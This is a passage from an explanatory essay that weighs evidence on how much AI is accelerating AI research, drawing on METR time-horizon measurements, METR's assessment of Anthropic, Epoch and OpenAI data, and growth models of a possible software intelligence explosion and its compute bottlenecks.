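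For these reasons, one of the measure's main creators wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision, though he or she stood by the core results. That seems right. There is strong evidence of rapid exponential growth up to early 2026, but only weak evidence that a particular model has a horizon of 12 hours rather than 6 or 30.

In November METR tried to raise the limit on the task lengths it could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a new collection that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on the automatically scored tasks was still exponential. Agents did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design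 new tests of AI systems, for example, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Even there, the best models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Has progress accelerated?

METR's measurements alone can't show whether AI progress in general has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this on four measures:

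- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Since a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, Epoch fitted each one to only the earlier data and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test.

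Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two separate straight lines predicted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models, which first came out in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and their developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models than among earlier ones, and there was also a one-time jump.

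This pattern suggests that progress changed from one steady rate to a faster steady rate, rather than getting faster every year, as it would if AI were increasingly speeding up its own development. But some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine which kind of acceleration had taken place. Its data also ended in the spring, too early to capture any effect from the agents that came later in the year.

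WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

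### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these trends reveal little about real jobs. Naam extrapolated 80% horizons from METR's results using models' ECI scores, then compared them with the same models' horizons based on data on the tasks that agents do inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The equivalent ratios for *AI 2027* were 111 at OpenAI and 114 at Google.

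He also extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that agents could do real tasks with 80% reliability only up to a length of about 12 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they don't compare one company's agents with a stronger model.

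OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at jobs that researchers gave them. It grouped the jobs by an estimate of how long they would take a person and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs.

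Naam's figures come from OpenAI's November 18 follow-up, which has the same main title. In it, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Results varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. For Google, Naam used the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a technical summary on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which the company updated on October 13.

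OpenAI agrees that its agents do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The dispute is over what the 33-fold gap means. There are good reasons not to interpret it as a 33-fold shortfall in ability.

An 80% success rate is a demanding threshold for real work, because some requests are impossible or too unclear for anyone to complete. If 15% of requests were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With the β of 0.6 used earlier, this would cut its 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, and its 50% horizon to only about two-thirds, even though the agent was no less capable. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

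OpenAI's figures are consistent with something like this. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, at least ten times the 12-minute 80% horizon that Naam's ratio implies. By METR's formula, a gap this large means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents must be failing many short tasks for reasons other than length. Naam has responded to the objection about impossible tasks, and to the objections that ECI may be the wrong basis for comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

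The hours may not be equivalent either. METR times people who are new to the project, whereas an estimate for a job inside OpenAI may assume a researcher who knows the code. If so, a one-hour task at OpenAI involves more work than one of METR's one-hour tasks. Some of the gap could also come from the extrapolation, because the extrapolated horizons are beyond the range that METR could measure reliably.

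These points could plausibly explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Naam finds that it is growing. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, though four months of data is not enough to settle the question. The rise may look slow because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI did observe researchers delegating more high-level tasks during the year.

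Naam is right that a manager can't give an agent with an extrapolated horizon of one day a typical day's work and expect to find it done. But the claim that the charts are wrong is too strong, because METR never claimed to measure typical work. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

Horizons can also be longer on some kinds of task. Greenblatt estimated in March that agents' 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks was between a month and several years, at least when the tasks needed few new ideas. He had spent an hour or two writing instructions and then set agents to work on two very large projects of this kind, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the agents often chose the wrong thing to do next. But they could write their own tests and keep fixing whatever failed, so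 their bad decisions rarely did lasting damage.

When Greenblatt gave agents a difficult AI research problem that was easy to check, they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They had few good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks little current AI research resembles big software projects, because many experiments are expensive to check and others take good judgment to choose or interpret. An agent with a time horizon of months on one part of the job could therefore still leave people doing the parts that delay the rest.

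## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Agents with long time horizons may not make researchers faster, because people still write the instructions, check the results and wait for experiments to finish. Measuring the speedup directly requires comparing how long people take with and without AI, and the best-known comparison found that AI slowed them down.

### The 2025 trial and its follow-up

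In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a METR note on uplift at Anthropic.

The slowdown found in the trial is now out of date. The developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they were slower partly because they were inexperienced with AI. But the trial also showed that experts can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a reason to distrust surveys of AI users.

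METR then began a follow-up study, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data on how AI accelerates developers. By then METR was struggling to get a fair sample because many developers didn't want to give up AI for half of their tasks. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no speedup, however carefully METR randomizes. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because developers give up more by working without it. According to Kwa, developers' preference for AI ruled out a randomized trial of its current effect. METR relied on a survey instead, in which a wide range of engineers and researchers reported an average uplift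 of around 2x.

### Staff surveys and code at Anthropic

Anthropic's March 2026 poll, in which the median researcher reported about four times the output with AI, has the same weakness, because respondents had to imagine doing their projects without it. The poll did ask about projects they would have been working on anyway, so it should exclude extra work they took on only because AI made it easy.

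Anthropic's February risk report cited an earlier survey of this kind as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

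It is also unclear what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one straightforward interpretation: Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers an uplift that large very unlikely. Someone who answered "4x" could have meant only that they write code four times as fast.

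OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3x. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, losing 30% of research compute cuts software progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former rate, and labor would have to be about 1.3 times as productive to make up for it. However, GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the uplift compared with having no AI must be larger.

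Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To work out what it might mean for research, Kwa started with a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 0.5 and AI sped up nothing else, eight times as much code would give 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output.

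The formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree, but Kwa found that varying this assumption barely changes the estimate, which stays between about 2.75x and 3.1x. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI made coding more than 20 times faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers will code nearly all day, and a fourfold hourly speedup is enough to produce that much code.

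The more important question is whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate. Kwa discounts for this, assumes AI helps less with high-stakes code, and gets an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.

Some of the extra code may also do little for research. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so it didn't save four years of anyone's time. Kwa's best guess in July was that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x, though others at METR disagreed.

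Anthropic has also tested agents on research itself. In April it published an experiment in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

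### Engineering effort on OpenAI's Codex

Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's work because the code for Codex, its coding agent, is public. Epoch AI collected 7,524 changes to Codex from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on those by 41 core contributors. Epoch had three language models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, took the median estimate, and added up the hours for each contributor on each working day.

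In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days measured contained work that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only about two days out of 101. It was still around 1% in the last quarter of 2025, then jumped to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's code output rose at about the same time, from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level. Since two companies show a similar jump, it is less likely that either result is an accident of how one of them counts code.

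Epoch considers its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and nobody has checked these particular estimates against human timings. Because Codex is a product, faster work on it doesn't show that OpenAI is discovering better training methods sooner.

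### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for the assessment of Anthropic that it released on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

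Anthropic could turn down METR's requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance.

METR mainly wanted to measure the pace of progress rather than how much AI raised staff productivity. It compared growth in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

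| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x–2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x–2.9x |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from varying other choices, such as METR's assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to how much can be concluded from the benchmarks.

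The unreleased models strengthen the case that the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including the newer internal models makes that harder to argue, and it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

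Most, but not all, of the METR team estimated a speedup of about 2x for well-specified tasks. The estimate doesn't cover open-ended work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that qualification and reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago.

### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

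METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR reached the figure by weighing interviews and internal data against other possible causes. It was confident training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI was behind most of the acceleration by October 2026.

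The interviewees gave different accounts. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but were trying far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that AI sped up their own work by as much as 12x in October, but they voted by emoji and without much thought, so METR gave the results little weight.

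Tadepalli calculates that if the uplift were even 7x, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree with either claim.

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. For now, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping people. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

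Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. It also redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, according to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

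So the case for 80% depends largely on trusting METR. That trust has some basis, because METR controlled its own conclusions, openly criticized the redactions and acknowledged that it might lose future access for doing so. But even with access to the redacted evidence, METR called its estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen 1.9-fold and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it about 1.7-fold.

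### Anthropic's twofold threshold

These figures matter to Anthropic because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it expects the pace to double, even if that hasn't happened yet, but a doubling caused by faster growth in compute or other inputs doesn't count.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident of this than before because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains (Benzinga, 2026).

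In the private version of the same risk report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was over two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the report's leading indicators. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

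METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic already has.

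Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how the company defines it. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was well short of a doubling attributable to AI. If AI alone has to double the pace of progress, METR's central figures put Anthropic below the threshold, at about 1.7x. But as Cotra summarizes the July policy, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, and METR's central figures come very close to meeting that standard.

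The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of improvement from before AI contributed much, while METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate before AI began to help, it would have to be improving at more than twice METR's baseline rate to meet the threshold. METR's judgment that a crossing was plausible therefore seems better supported than a firm yes or no.

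### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in the compute used for experiments. He thinks faster growth there is extremely likely, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test. The researcher quoted by METR said people now try far more ideas, which takes more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its earlier trend implied, this alone would raise the overall pace 1.24-fold.

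As a rough estimate, Greenblatt's formula assigns 55% of the acceleration in software progress to labor and 45% to compute for experiments, if both have grown by the same factor. Multiplying labor's 55% by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half in his later post.

His argument is plausible, but he infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, since the company hasn't published the relevant figures. A chip used for experiments can't also train the next model or serve paying customers. With chips in short supply, Anthropic may have given researchers far less extra compute than they could have used.

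Figures on how Anthropic divides its compute would help. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track three things, including compute allocation. But partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety.

METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because acceleration "due to AI" can mean either what AI directly produced by improving labor or everything that would disappear without AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra productivity nor the extra chips. METR's 80% could then be the share of the acceleration that would disappear without AI, even though better labor directly produced only 44%. The distinction matters for the threshold,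 which excludes acceleration from compute, and for forecasts, because Anthropic can't keep increasing the share of its chips used for experiments forever.

Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its models made a similar jump and then also improved at a steady, faster rate. Perhaps Anthropic was late to get the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

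This is a strong objection because it explains both the size and the timing of the change by something that had already happened at another company. It is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress is still fast a year later. The AECI trend can't settle that, because a one-time switch to a faster rate would so far look much the same as an ongoing acceleration. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as agents improve, whereas a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning would leave it roughly steady.

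Google's recent progress is another reason to doubt that AI uplift is now decisive. If it were, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli notes that Google's newest Gemini models have largely caught up on public benchmarks, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This progress is only modest evidence, because Anthropic may still have a large lead in models it hasn't released.

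Anthropic's scores may also exaggerate its progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's independent tests. It also suggests that Mythos Preview may have used an unusually large amount of compute, in which case progress would slow as compute returned to trend. METR's finding on training compute makes such a temporary jump less likely, but METR listed overfitting to benchmarks as one reason its estimate could be too high.

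The 1.4x result, which includes all developers' models, could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Its old rate of progress would then have been faster than it looked, and the later acceleration smaller. If the old rate was 25% higher, for example, the acceleration would be about 1.5x instead of 1.9x. But METR suggests that Anthropic may instead tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the 1.4x figure would partly reflect distortions in other companies' scores, and the 1.9x could still be right.

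The more skeptical estimates, a 1.4-fold acceleration with 44% of it due to AI, imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's central figures imply 1.7 times. The true figure is probably between the two, and more likely in the upper half of that range, because METR's team saw the redacted evidence and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much of the remaining speedup came from chips, new hires or a late start with reinforcement learning.

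## Whether faster research would feed on itself

METR's central figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Progress could settle at that speed or keep accelerating. Continued acceleration would need a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labor, that labor and the experiments it directs produce better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better models. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. An intelligence explosion would happen only if the loop improves models fast enough to overcome this growing difficulty.

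Most models of this feedback loop hold the number of chips fixed. Developers can use better software almost immediately, but new chips depend on factories that take years to build, so the fastest acceleration would have to come from software.

### The growth model and its threshold

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, it relates the growth of software to research effort:

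growth rate of S ∝ E^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given number of chips, and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labor grows in proportion to S. The researchers also need compute for experiments, K:

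E = S^a · K^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of labor in research, between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the first equation and holding K fixed gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(aλ − β)

Growth accelerates only if aλ is greater than β. If they are equal, software doubles at regular intervals. If aλ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with no compute bottleneck (a = 1). It uses published estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The exponent is then 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The table compares this with a case in which labor and experiments matter equally (a = ½), where the exponent is −0.31.

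| Doubling of software | No compute bottleneck (a = 1) | Labor and experiments matter equally (a = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 25 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 111 months |

Without the bottleneck, nine doublings take 17 months, and software progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. With the bottleneck, they take more than nine years.

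Both columns start from today's pace, so they leave out the jump in labor when AI takes over the research. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. That could make progress much faster even if aλ is below β, although the pace would then decline unless compute kept growing. So Davidson can expect full automation to double or triple the pace of progress without being confident that the pace would keep rising.

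The value of λ is suspiciously high. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Reducing λ to 1 and β by the same proportion does not change the threshold, but a tenfold acceleration then takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The model also treats better software only as more copies of the same researcher. Toby Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, the research group where Davidson works. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology, which gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Before full automation, the second effect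 matters a great deal, because extra copies of an AI can't do the tasks still left to people.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. It measures how much software improves as research inputs grow. If software efficiency has quadrupled each time inputs doubled, r is 2. With compute fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes a × r > 1.

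In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the lower bounds for the other two fields were 0.73 and 0.38.

Paper counts miss ideas from elsewhere. Language models depend on residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI's own inputs after ChatGPT came out. Each year, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. Weighting the inputs by their share of research spending gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

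Those shares matter even more for the value of a. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, which suggests that a is only a third. Their estimates of r must then be divided by three, which puts all of them below the threshold.

The estimate that software efficiency triples each year may be much too low. In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. A tenfold improvement raises OpenAI's r to about 2. But if a is a third, software efficiency would have to improve about 32-fold a year to reach the threshold, which is within Ho's range but far above his best guess. The case for an explosion therefore depends at least as much on how badly researchers need extra chips as on how quickly ideas run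 out.

Even a loop that starts above the threshold must eventually drop below it, because there is a limit to what software can get out of a chip. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. The effective compute used in training has been growing about tenfold a year, so that would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. If r fell steadily from 1.7 to zero over ten orders of magnitude, growth would accelerate only for about the first four, a 10,000-fold improvement, even with no compute bottleneck.

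### When researchers are short of chips

With a fixed value of a, more labor always helps, however much there already is. But it may not help if every chip is already running an experiment. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

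Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each possibility means for a loop with fixed compute:

| Elasticity σ | Effect of more and more AI labor | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labor can replace experiments | λ > β |
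| Exactly 1 | Labor keeps the same weight, a | aλ > β |
| Below 1 | Fixed compute caps research effort | β < 0 |

A negative β means ideas get easier to find as software improves. If that were true, an unchanging team of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so an elasticity below 1 practically rules out a lasting explosion on fixed compute.

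It doesn't rule out a large speedup. If labor and compute start with equal weight and λ is 1, even unlimited labor can speed up software progress only by a factor of:

maximum speedup = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

The maximum speedup is 2x at an elasticity of 0.5, 4x at two-thirds, and about 30x at 0.83. Davidson discusses the last case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. A 30-fold speedup would be alarming even if it never became an explosion, so it matters how soon compute becomes a bottleneck as well as whether it does.

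Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily toward compute, then compute and researchers must be good substitutes. The data showed such a shift, giving an estimate for σ of 2.58.

But larger models may need larger experiments. In an alternative version of their model, Whitfill and Wu count how many experiments close to the size of the best models a company can afford. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace these experiments with people. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't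 allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. The first version's result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the threshold is within the margin of error.

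The disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. If they do, AI researchers with good judgment could learn a lot from tests that use little compute. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for frontier training runs and experiments by the same proportion, and companies would probably use the freed compute to train a better model.

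### Training time and algorithms that need scale

In the table's faster case, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, which is less time than a frontier training run that can last three months or more. The same calculation gives infinitely many doublings in the first 19 months, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

Ord shows that software quality could reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrank rapidly toward zero. If that time were fixed, this couldn't happen however large each improvement was, but growth could still be extremely fast. For example, if each generation took three months and four successive generations improved software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, software would be 1,024 times better after a year.

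Developers can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and better algorithms can shorten the training needed to reach a given level. Nobody knows how much either approach could speed up progress. Training time is therefore a strong argument against an explosion that takes days, but a weak one against several years' worth of progress in a single year.

Some algorithms create a different problem because they help mainly in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small versions of two kinds of language model, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to a run of 10^23 operations, they estimated that this and later innovations together raised efficiency more than 20,000-fold,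 with most of the gain coming from two changes whose benefits grew with scale.

If this pattern is typical, past software progress came partly from buying more chips, and estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing. An army of AI researchers might invent excellent algorithms and have no computer large enough to benefit from them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case:

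capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used in training. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips.

The evidence that real AI progress works this way is suggestive at best. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks that better training data explains this more easily. AI can help produce such data, at least for work that a computer can check.

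AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute. Training is then only about twice as efficient, and the remaining step limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and while it lasts, it could look just like the start of an explosion.

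### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

METR's assessment gave forecasters a new way to estimate the strength of the loop. On November 6, Cotra calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be if AI has doubled the company's overall pace. Her calculation has three steps:

1. **Software progress must have sped up by more than the overall pace.** Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate. If software used to account for half of progress, it must now be improving three times as fast, and if it accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. She widens the range to 2–3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
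2. **Labor must have increased by the square of that.** Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, and that experiment compute also stayed on trend. Doubling software progress then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
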